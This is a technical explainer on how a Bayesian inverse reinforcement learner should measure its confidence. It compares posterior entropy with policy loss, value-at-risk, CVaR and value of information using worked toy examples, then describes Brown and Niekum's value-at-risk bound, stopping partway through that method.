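# How a reward learner should judge its confidence: posterior entropy or policy loss

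## Reward posteriors, entropy, policy loss and the value of information

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. The learner, usually a robot or a program, observes the person's behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to situations the person would prefer. It then plans its own behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use this method when a task is too complex for anyone to write the reward function by hand.

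In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) ask when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. One of their examples is a household robot learning to put dishes away. Suppose its owner has shown it twice where a cup goes, and it must decide whether to work alone or request another demonstration. The robot has no access to the owner's true reward function, so it cannot use that function to check its plan. It does have a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the two demonstrations, and it must base any statement of confidence on that distribution.

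A robot can judge its confidence by entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution over rewards is. It can also calculate how much its chosen behaviour would lose under the rewards that remain likely. These measures can disagree, and defining either one exactly takes some mathematics.

### Environments, policies and values

The usual model of the robot's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) and a distribution $S_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner knows all of these except $R$.

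A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, a probability distribution over actions. Its value under a reward $R$ is the discounted total that it collects on average:

$$V_R^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The Q-value is the value of taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

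$$Q_R^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_R^\pi(s').$$

A star marks optimal values, so $V_R^*$ is the value of an optimal policy for $R$, and $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally.

Many papers also assume that the reward is linear in features. Each state has a vector $\phi(s)$ of measurable properties (the cup is upright, the cup is on the high shelf), and $R(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$ for some vector of weights $w$. Learning the reward then means learning $w$. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption does not reduce expressive power, since the features themselves can be non-linear. The value of a policy is then $w^\top\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. The value of a fixed policy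 is therefore linear in the reward, so the policy's average value over many candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward.

### Inferring a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical set of demonstrations contains too little information to identify a single reward, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over rewards. The learner starts from a prior $P(R)$, its distribution before seeing any data. They suggested a uniform prior when the learner knows nothing about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably carry almost no reward, and a Beta prior when a few goal states carry nearly all of it.

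The learner also needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, and errs less often when the error would be costly:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_R^*(s,a)\big)}{Z_R(s)},\qquad Z_R(s) = \sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_R^*(s,a')\big).$$

The denominator $Z_R(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach optimal ones. Most work assumes that the learner knows $\beta$. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so that the probability of a whole set of demonstrations $D$ is the product of the probabilities of its state-action pairs. (Their own derivation treats the denominator above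 as a constant, although it depends on $R$. Brown and Niekum, like Trinh and colleagues, use the full expression.) Bayes' rule then gives the reward posterior:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,R).$$

In a toy version of the dish robot, the cup belongs in either the left or the right cupboard. The correct cupboard is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the task ends after one choice, and $\beta = 1$. The owner then opens the correct cupboard with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73. The robot starts from even odds, and each demonstration of "left" multiplies the odds in favour of left by $e$. The probability of left is 0.88 after two such demonstrations and 0.98 after four.

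Real problems have far too many candidate rewards to enumerate this way, so the learner draws samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward vector on a grid and solves for the optimal policy there. It then proposes a neighbouring vector and checks whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, it updates the policy with a few steps of policy iteration (a standard planning method), which takes much less computation than planning from scratch. The walk moves to the neighbour with probability $\min\{1, P(\text{new})/P(\text{old})\}$, and repeats. This rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the learner never has to compute the constant missing from the proportionality above. After enough steps the learner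 has a list of rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$ and can estimate a posterior expectation by averaging over the list.

### What demonstrations leave open

More data narrow the posterior, but they can't help a learner distinguish between two reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Every possible demonstration is equally probable under both, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities.

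Scale is the simplest case. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations from a perfectly optimal person can't reveal the constant. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person do reveal it if the learner knows $\beta$, because larger rewards make mistakes rarer. But $\beta$ and the reward enter the likelihood only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability the same. If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner again can't determine the scale. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by setting the length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert_1 = 1$. Without a convention like this, a loss measured in reward units could be any size.

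Shaping terms are less obvious. They add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions can't affect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even a complete record of a Boltzmann-rational policy doesn't determine the shaping term, or how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays fixed. Making rewards depend only on the state, as in the definitions above, removes the second ambiguity and most shaping. But in a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every state's reward still doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

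Skalse and colleagues show that trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational person carry no information about the rewards of transitions that cannot be reached from the starting states. The robot's two demonstrations leave a much larger gap, since they include cups but no knives. A demonstration can still be informative about a state it doesn't include, because a person's decision to pass up an action is evidence about the rewards it would lead to. But if a reward affects neither the actions taken nor their alternatives, its posterior is the same as its prior.

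Much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution over outcomes and positive scaling. The ambiguity that remains after unlimited Boltzmann-rational data therefore doesn't affect which policy is best, provided the learner acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee when the transition function changes. They also found that a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This last result matters for every measure of confidence discussed below, because they all take the posterior as given, and a posterior built on a wrong model can be narrow and wrong.

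### Entropy and information gain

For a finite set of candidate rewards, the posterior entropy is

$$H(R\mid D) = -\sum_R P(R\mid D)\log P(R\mid D).$$

Posterior entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the cup example, entropy starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.53 bits after two demonstrations and 0.13 bits after four.

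When rewards vary continuously, an integral over the posterior density $p$ replaces the sum:

$$h(R\mid D) = -\int p(R\mid D)\log p(R\mid D)\,dR.$$

This differential entropy still falls as the density concentrates, but it has no natural zero. A uniform density on an interval of length one half has an entropy of $-1$ bit. Halving the unit used for $k$ separate reward numbers doubles each number and adds $k$ bits to the entropy.

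Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from an observation the learner has not made yet. Write $q$ for a query, meaning a request to a person for a demonstration, an action label, a comparison or an answer, and $y$ for the reply. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(R\mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y\mid q,D}\big[H(R\mid D,y)\big].$$

A particular reply can raise the entropy, and a surprising one often does, but the average entropy over possible replies cannot rise. In the cup example, a third demonstration would reduce the entropy by about 0.07 bits on average. This expected reduction is also called the mutual information between reply and reward. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) note in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising it is equivalent to maximising the expected log-probability that the learner will assign to the true reward after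 the reply.

The formula can measure information gain about any uncertain quantity, not just $R$, including how much a policy loses. Some query rules also use entropies of behaviour. Policy entropy is the entropy of the learner's belief about the demonstrator's action probabilities in a state. Action entropy is the entropy of the demonstrator's next action under the learner's prediction $\hat p$, or $-\sum_a \hat p(a\mid s)\log\hat p(a\mid s)$.

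### Policy loss and its tail

Policy loss compares a policy with the best one available, under the same reward:

$$L(\pi,R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi.$$

Policy loss is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi$ is optimal for $R$. Researchers also call it expected value difference or regret. The true $R$ is unknown, but the learner can compute the loss for each reward sampled from the posterior, which gives a distribution over losses. After two demonstrations, the policy "always left" has a loss of 0 with probability 0.88 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.12.

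The policy being evaluated is usually either the MAP (maximum a posteriori) policy or the Bayes policy. The MAP policy is optimal for the single most probable reward. The Bayes policy has the highest value averaged over the posterior, and so the lowest expected loss. Ramachandran and Amir proved that one can find the Bayes policy by averaging the sampled rewards and planning for the average, without searching through policies against every sample. Their proof uses the fact that value is linear in the reward.

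An average can hide a small chance of disaster. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss. For a level $\alpha$ such as 0.95,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \inf\{z : P(L(\pi,R)\le z\mid D)\ge\alpha\},$$

the smallest figure that the loss stays within with probability at least $\alpha$. For "always left" after two demonstrations it is 1 at the 0.95 level, because a loss of zero has a probability of only 0.88. After four it is 0. (With a finite list of sampled rewards the quantile is itself an estimate, and a careful learner adds a margin for that.)

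VaR is blind to how bad things get beyond the quantile. Conditional value-at-risk averages over that region:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du.$$

The CVaR is the mean loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior. After four demonstrations, the wrong cupboard has a probability of 0.018. That makes up a little over a third of the worst 5%, so the CVaR is 0.36 even though the VaR is 0.

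### The value of an answer

The expected value of information (EVOI) puts a query in the same units as the reward. It is the expected rise in the value of the learner's best policy if the reply arrives before the learner acts:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\mid q,D}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D,y}[V_R^\pi]\Big] - \max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}[V_R^\pi].$$

The subtracted term is the value of the current Bayes policy, and the other term is the value the learner can expect after it receives the reply and replans. The difference is positive only if some possible reply would improve the plan. Before any demonstration, the robot can only guess, which has an expected value of 0.5. One demonstration raises that to 0.73, so its EVOI is 0.23. After two demonstrations of "left", the EVOI of a third is zero, because left would remain the better choice even if the owner then opened the right cupboard.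 A query that has no value alone can still have value as part of a series. Three further demonstrations together have an EVOI of about 0.03, because the owner could open the right cupboard all three times.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the same quantity for a reply that reveals the true reward outright:

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}[V_R^*] - \max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}[V_R^\pi].$$

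No query can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Rearranging the terms shows that EVPI equals the expected policy loss of the Bayes policy, which is 0.12 for the robot after two demonstrations.

### Reporting, stopping and asking

The requirements for a measure of confidence depend on how the learner uses it. The simplest use is to report it to a person. Brown and Niekum imagine a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it on patients, the staff would want a trustworthy upper limit on how much worse its policy is than the best one. They need to be able to interpret that number on its own, so the scale of the reward has to be fixed first.

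Deciding when to stop learning requires a threshold as well. Trinh and colleagues let the robot declare that it has enough demonstrations when

$$P\big(L(\pi,R)\le\varepsilon\mid D\big)\ge\alpha,$$

with the loss in normalised form. That is the same as requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\le\varepsilon$. They illustrate the rule with a small grid in which a person teaches a robot to reach a goal while some squares carry a heavy penalty. Two demonstrations leave the relative cost of the squares too uncertain and the robot asks for more; after another two it stops. Here somebody has to choose $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, and the choice depends on what a failure would cost.

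To choose its next query, the learner scores each query it could make, using information gain, EVOI or some other function, and picks the highest. It needs only the ranking, not a readable unit or a threshold, so differential entropy's lack of a natural zero doesn't matter. But the learner has to compute each score before it knows the reply, averaging over everything the person might do. The right score depends on what the learner is for. Bajgar and colleagues separate the case where the reward itself is of interest, as when researchers study what motivates a mouse in a maze, from the case where the reward is only a means to a good policy. A learner that needs only the policy may not need more detail about the rewards in a state once it knows that one action is better than another there, whereas a researcher who wants to know the reward would keep asking.

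## A small decision problem in which entropy and policy loss disagree

A learner can be very unsure about a reward and still know how best to act. It can also be almost sure of the reward and risk a large loss. Both situations can arise in a task with one choice between two actions, A and B. A policy is then a choice of action, and a reward function is a pair of numbers giving the rewards for A and B.

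### Two beliefs

In belief 1, the learner knows that B's reward is 1, and its posterior for A's reward is uniform over the eight whole numbers from 3 to 10. The posterior entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, the maximum for eight candidates. But A is the better action under every candidate, so choosing A has zero policy loss whichever one is true, and its expected loss, VaR and CVaR are also zero. A reply revealing A's reward would have an information gain of 3 bits and an EVOI of zero.

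In belief 2, the learner knows that B pays 0. A pays 1 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04. The entropy is

$$-0.96\log_2 0.96 - 0.04\log_2 0.04 \approx 0.24\text{ bits}.$$

The MAP policy chooses A, because A is the better action under the more probable reward. If A's reward is actually −100, choosing A loses 100 relative to B, whose reward is 0, so the expected loss of A is $0.04 \times 100 = 4$. The Bayes policy chooses B, because A's expected reward is $0.96 - 4 = -3.04$. Choosing B loses 1 when A's reward is 1, so its expected loss is 0.96.

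Suppose a learner stops asking questions once its posterior entropy is below 1 bit, and then acts on the most probable reward. Under belief 1 it would keep asking, although no reply could improve its choice. Under belief 2 it would stop and choose A.

Measures of policy loss also disagree with each other under belief 2:

| Measure | A (MAP policy) | B (Bayes policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 0.96 |
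| 0.95-VaR | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99-VaR | 100 | 1 |
| 0.95-CVaR | 80 | 1 |

With probability 0.96, A has a loss of 0 and B has a loss of 1, so their 0.95-VaRs are 0 and 1 respectively. A learner that minimised 0.95-VaR would choose A, while a learner that minimised any other measure in the table would choose B. The CVaR of A is 80 because the bad outcome makes up four fifths of the worst 5% of the posterior.

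If the bad payment were −1,000,000 instead of −100, the expected loss of A would be 40,000 and its CVaR 800,000, but its 0.95-VaR would still be zero and the entropy would still be 0.24 bits. Raising the level to 0.99 would capture this loss, but 0.99-VaR can still miss any disaster with a probability of up to 0.01. An upper bound on VaR computed from sampled rewards, such as Brown and Niekum's, has the same limitation. So does the "probably approximately correct" standard that Bajgar and colleagues use, which requires a policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, A meets that standard even for $\varepsilon = 0$.

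The choice of measure greatly affects when A is the better choice. Let $p$ be the probability that A yields −100. Under 0.95-CVaR, A is better only if $p$ is below 1 in 2,000. The limit rises to 1 in 101 under expected loss and 1 in 20 under 0.95-VaR.

### Expected loss and the value of perfect information

The expected loss of B under belief 2 is also the most that a perfect answer could be worth. To see why, take any policy $\pi$ and average its loss over the reward posterior:

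$$\mathbb{E}[L(\pi,R)] = \mathbb{E}[V_R^*] - \mathbb{E}[V_R^\pi].$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the Bayes policy, which maximises the second, has the lowest expected loss:

$$\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[L(\pi,R)] = \mathbb{E}[V_R^*] - \max_\pi\mathbb{E}[V_R^\pi] = \mathrm{EVPI}.$$

Under belief 2, a learner that knew the true reward would choose A when its reward is 1 and B otherwise, and would receive 0.96 on average. The Bayes policy receives 0, so the EVPI is 0.96, which equals the expected loss of B.

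For any other policy, the expected loss is the EVPI plus the amount by which the policy's expected value falls short of the Bayes policy's. For A, the EVPI is 0.96 and the shortfall is 3.04. The learner can remove the shortfall by switching to B, but it needs more information to remove the 0.96. So a high expected loss is not always a reason to ask for more demonstrations, because the learner may have picked the wrong policy for what it already believes.

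Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, define EVPI as the most that a decision-maker would pay for the answer. They prove that it is never negative, because choosing the best action for each outcome yields at least as much on average as choosing one action for all outcomes. They add that this price generally differs from the difference in expected utility unless the decision-maker is risk-neutral. The identity above holds here because the learner maximises expected reward.

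### What low entropy guarantees

Entropy does limit expected loss in one direction. Suppose there are finitely many candidate rewards, let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the most probable one, and let $L_{\max}$ be the largest loss that the MAP policy could suffer under any of them. The MAP policy has no loss under the most probable reward and at most $L_{\max}$ under the others, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\pi_{\mathrm{MAP}},R)] \le (1-p_{\max})\,L_{\max}.$$

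The entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log_2 P(R\mid D)$. No candidate has a probability above $p_{\max}$, so each term in that average is at least $-\log_2 p_{\max}$, and therefore $H \ge -\log_2 p_{\max}$. Rearranging gives $p_{\max} \ge 2^{-H}$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\pi_{\mathrm{MAP}},R)] \le \left(1-2^{-H}\right)L_{\max}.$$

The expected loss of the Bayes policy is no higher, so the bound also applies to it. The bound can be exact. For example, if a cup belongs in one of eight equally likely cupboards and choosing any wrong one gives a loss of 1, the entropy is 3 bits and the expected loss is $1-2^{-3} = 7/8$.

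Under belief 2 the bound is about 15.5, while A's actual expected loss is 4. For the bound to guarantee an expected loss of at most 1 when the largest loss is 100, the entropy has to be below about 0.0145 bits. With two candidates, that means a probability of about 0.9987 for the more probable one, although 0.99 would be enough to keep the expected loss at 1. The bound also requires a value for $L_{\max}$, which the learner can't get from the entropy. A designer who sets one entropy threshold for every task in effect assumes that no task has much more at stake than the others.

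The converse fails, since a low expected loss puts no limit on the entropy. If A's reward could be any whole number from 3 to $n+2$ with equal probability, the entropy would be $\log_2 n$, which grows without limit as $n$ grows. The loss of choosing A over B would still be zero. The eight cupboards and belief 1 both have 3 bits of entropy, but the best choice has an expected loss of 7/8 with the cupboards and zero under belief 1.

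If we swap the probabilities in belief 2, so that A gives a reward of −100 with probability 0.96 and 1 with probability 0.04, the entropy is still 0.24 bits, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which rewards they belong to. The MAP policy is now B, with an expected loss of 0.04.

### How the description of the reward changes the entropy

Entropy also depends on how finely the learner divides up the possibilities. Suppose a designer adds a detail to belief 2 that has no bearing on the choice, such as the reward in a state the robot can never reach. When A gives reward 1, this detail has 32 equally likely values. One candidate with probability 0.96 becomes 32 candidates with probability 0.03 each, and the entropy rises from 0.24 to 5.04 bits. The expected losses of A and B stay the same. But the most probable candidate is now the one in which A gives reward −100, so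 the MAP policy switches from A to B.

Continuous rewards bring a related problem. Suppose one designer describes a reward by a number $\theta$ and another describes it by $\phi = g(\theta)$, where $g$ is smooth and one-to-one. Stretching the scale spreads the same probability over a longer interval, so the density at each point is divided by $|g'(\theta)|$. The differential entropy therefore changes to

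$$h(\phi) = h(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2|g'(\theta)|\big].$$

Changing the units adds a constant to the entropy. Other changes of description add a term that depends on the belief, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose robot X thinks A's pay is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and robot Y thinks it is uniformly distributed between 10 and 14. The entropy of the pay itself is 0 bits for X and 2 bits for Y, so Y is less certain about the amount. The entropy of the base-2 logarithm of the pay is about −0.03 bits for X and −1.05 bits for Y, so X is less certain about the pay in percentage terms.

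If B's reward is 0.5, both robots should choose A, and the loss is zero under either description. Policy loss depends on the reward itself, so relabelling the reward doesn't affect it. Two designers can still get different losses if one starts from a uniform prior on the reward and the other from a uniform prior on its logarithm, because those priors express different beliefs. The MAP policy can depend on the description, because changing the description can move the peak of a density.

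In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) define the entropy of a continuous distribution relative to a base measure, which assigns a size to each region of possible values, and note that changing the base measure changes the entropy. If the base measure is itself a probability distribution, such as the prior, the entropy equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Morris DeGroot points out in *Changes in Utility as Information* that this divergence stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of description.

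Information gain also stays the same when the parameterization changes. The term $\mathbb{E}[\log_2|g'(\theta)|]$ appears in the entropy before a reply and, on average, in the entropy after it, so it cancels from the difference. A learner can therefore rank queries by information gain under any parameterization and get the same order. A threshold on differential entropy, however, has a definite meaning only for a fixed parameterization.

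### Every loss has its own entropy

Statisticians worked out how entropy relates to loss long before anyone applied either to learned rewards. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's measure to design experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, considered a family of uncertainty measures and argued that the choice among them typically depends on what the knowledge is for. If the experimenter can list the actions and their losses, the measure should presumably follow from those losses.

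The construction takes one line. Suppose that someone with belief $P$ about the reward must choose an act $a$, and then suffers a loss $\ell(R,a)$ that depends on the true reward. The uncertainty in $P$ is the lowest expected loss that this person can achieve:

$$H_\ell(P) = \inf_a \mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[\ell(R,a)\big].$$

Grünwald and Dawid call this the generalised entropy of the loss $\ell$. Shannon entropy is the case where the act is to report a distribution $q$ over rewards and the loss is $-\log q(R)$, known as log loss. Reporting $q$ instead of the actual belief $p$ adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_R p(R)\log\big(p(R)/q(R)\big)$, to the expected loss. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$, so the best report is $p$, and its expected loss is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_R p(R)\log p(R)$.

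Other decisions give other measures. The Brier score in the table below is the squared distance between the reported probabilities and a list with 1 for the true candidate and 0 for the rest.

| Decision | Loss | Resulting uncertainty | Belief 1 | Belief 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a distribution | Log loss | Shannon entropy | 3 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Report a distribution | Brier score | $1-\sum_R p(R)^2$ | 0.875 | 0.077 |
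| Name the true reward | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | $1-p_{\max}$ | 0.875 | 0.04 |
| Estimate what A pays | Squared error | Variance | 5.25 | 391.7 |
| Choose A or B | Policy loss | EVPI | 0 | 0.96 |

By the EVPI identity, EVPI is the generalised entropy of policy loss. A learner that has to identify the reward, or report a distribution over candidates, faces more uncertainty under belief 1, while one that has to estimate A's payoff or choose an action faces more under belief 2. Posterior entropy and expected policy loss rank the two beliefs differently because they measure uncertainty for different decisions.

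Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply this view to machine learning. They argue that the final decision and its loss determine the right measure of uncertainty, and they define the value of new data as the expected reduction in that uncertainty. With exact Bayesian updating, this value equals information gain under log loss and EVOI under policy loss.

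According to DeGroot, every suitably regular measure of this kind is the measure for some decision problem, so choosing one amounts to choosing a loss. This includes Shannon entropy, even though it may seem to involve no decision. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility. A blog post with the same title explains the conditions. The scientist reports a distribution and receives a score. The score must be strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report maximises its expected value, and local, meaning that it depends only on the density that the report gives to the true value. Any sufficiently smooth score that meets both conditions has the form $A\log q(\theta) + B(\theta)$, which leads to Shannon entropy.

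The post concedes that locality is harder to justify than honesty. Locality has a serious drawback for a reward learner, because the score ignores where a report puts the rest of its probability. Suppose A's true reward is 10, and two reports both give that value a probability of 0.01. One puts the rest of its probability on 9 and the other puts it on −100. Their log scores are identical, although a robot acting on the first report would usually choose well and a robot acting on the second would avoid A. The Brier score is proper but not local, so locality singles out the logarithm.

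The choice of loss can determine whether a reply makes the learner more or less confident. Suppose that under belief 2 a reply raises the probability of −100 from 0.04 to 0.5. The posterior entropy rises from 0.24 bits to 1 bit, but the expected loss of the Bayes policy falls from 0.96 to 0.5 because B is now more likely to be the right choice.

DeGroot argues that even a reply that increases uncertainty contains information. He measures this information by how much better the best decision under the new posterior is, judged by that posterior, than the decision the person would have made without the reply. This amount is never negative. For log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one, about 1.35 bits in this example. For the choice between A and B, it is zero because the learner would have chosen B anyway.

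All these measures take the learner's belief as given. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a choice can be optimal under a belief and still perform badly if the belief doesn't match reality. Suppose a robot gives the −100 payment a probability of 0.005. It chooses A, with an entropy of 0.045 bits and an expected loss of 0.5. If A actually pays −100 in 4% of such tasks, the robot's average loss is 4, which is 3.04 more than it would have been with the right probabilities. The robot can't detect this error from either measure, so someone has to test its belief against outside evidence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) includes that comparison in its definition of risk, with a bias term for the mismatch and separate terms for the model's uncertainty.

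### When the future tasks are unknown

The zero loss in belief 1 depends on A and B being the only actions. Suppose the learner can also choose an action C, which it knows pays 6. A still has the highest average pay, 6.5, so A remains the Bayes policy. But if A pays 3, 4 or 5, choosing it loses 3, 2 or 1 relative to C. The expected loss rises from 0 to $(3+2+1)/8 = 0.75$, and the 0.95-VaR rises from 0 to 3. The learner has received no new data, and its entropy is still 3 bits.

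This is the best argument for using entropy. A learner that had already learned A's reward would have had zero loss both before and after C appeared. More generally, the factor $1-2^{-H}$ in the bound does not depend on the available actions, so low entropy limits the expected loss on every task with the same candidate rewards, as long as the largest loss on that task is also limited. Bernardo makes a similar point about scientists, who typically have no clear idea how useful their results will be. Skalse and Abate's finding about changed environments also supports the argument, because an ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment may matter in another.

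A learner can also prepare for unknown tasks by keeping its whole posterior. In *The distinction between inference and decision*, Lindley (1977) observes that every decision problem depending on the same unknown quantity requires the same posterior, and concludes that it is useful to keep inference separate from decision. A robot that has stored its posterior can recompute the loss when C appears. But it may then find that it needs to ask more questions, and the person who could answer them may no longer be there.

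Defenders of policy loss can reply that the learner should average the loss over the tasks it might face. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention a random loss as one option when the true loss is hard to specify. If $t$ is a task drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and $L_t$ is the policy loss on that task, the averaged measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\rho}\Big[\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\big[L_t(\pi,R)\big]\Big].$$

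The minimum is inside the average because the learner will know which task it faces when it acts. If C is available in one task out of ten, the averaged loss under belief 1 is 0.075. If C is always available but its payoff, which the learner sees before choosing, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the averaged loss is 0.25.

Even when a learner doesn't know which task it will face, averaging the policy loss over possible tasks can show that one question is more useful than another that reduces entropy equally. Suppose the learner in the last example can ask one question before it meets a task and get a truthful answer. It could ask whether A pays more than 6, or whether A pays an even number. The answer to either question would reduce the entropy by exactly 1 bit. Knowing whether A pays more than 6 would reduce the averaged loss from 0.25 to 0.05. Knowing whether the number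 is even would not reduce it at all, because neither answer gives the learner a reason to change its choice at any value of C.

The difficulty is that somebody has to write down the distribution over tasks, and leaving out a dangerous one will make the average misleadingly low. Using Shannon entropy does not avoid this problem. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, and one of them has probability $p$. Imagine a ticket that costs $c$ and pays 1 if that candidate is the true reward. Declining the ticket loses $1-c$ if the candidate is true, and buying it loses $c$ if the candidate is false. The lower of the two expected losses is $\min\{p(1-c),\,(1-p)c\}$. Adding up these losses over all prices, with weight $1/(c(1-c))$, gives

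$$\int_0^1 \frac{\min\{p(1-c),\,(1-p)c\}}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \int_0^p\frac{1-p}{1-c}\,dc + \int_p^1\frac{p}{c}\,dc = -(1-p)\ln(1-p) - p\ln p.$$

This is the Shannon entropy in nats (1 nat is $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ bits). So for two candidates, entropy is a weighted total of losses over a fixed collection of tasks, each with at most 1 at stake. Under belief 2, choosing between A and B is like deciding whether to buy a ticket priced at 100/101, with all the stakes multiplied by 101.

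## Brown and Niekum's value-at-risk bound on policy loss

A learner can calculate its policy loss exactly when there are only two actions and a few candidate rewards, but with continuous rewards it has to derive a usable upper bound from the losses in a posterior sample. At the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Brown and Niekum published what they describe as the first practical method for doing this.

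The method accepts any policy, including a hand-written one. The user supplies the demonstrations and three numbers: the level $\alpha$ of the value-at-risk, an error probability $\delta$, and the demonstrator's rationality parameter, which Brown and Niekum call $c$ instead of $\beta$.

### From sampled rewards to a bound

The algorithm starts by sampling rewards from the posterior. Each reward is a weight vector with $\lVert w\rVert_1 = 1$, so the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. Brown and Niekum adapted PolicyWalk so that its steps preserve this total. For each pair of weights, the walk shifts a small amount of absolute value (0.01 in their gridworlds) from one weight to the other. The prior is uniform over all such vectors.

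Next, the algorithm computes the evaluated policy's loss, $Z_i = V_{R_i}^* - V_{R_i}^{\pi}$, under each sampled reward $R_i$. The second term, which equals $w_i^\top\mu(\pi)$, takes little computation because the feature counts $\mu(\pi)$ are the same for every sample. The first term requires an optimal plan for each sampled reward, but the sampler already computes that plan to calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations.

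Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route over two white cells and one red cell, or by a detour over five white cells. Each colour has a penalty per cell, and the two penalties add up to 1. If the penalty for a white cell is $x$, then (ignoring discounting) the total penalty is $2x + (1-x) = 1+x$ for the short route and $5x$ for the detour. The short route has a loss of $1-4x$ when $x$ is below 0.25, and no loss otherwise. A sampled reward with $x = 0.4$ gives a loss of 0, one with $x = 0.2$ gives 0.2, and one with $x = 0.05$ gives 0.8.

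The algorithm then sorts the losses from smallest to largest, $Y_1 \le Y_2 \le \dots \le Y_N$. With 1,000 samples, the 950th loss is an estimate of the 0.95-VaR, but it is too low about half the time, so the algorithm uses a loss further up the list.

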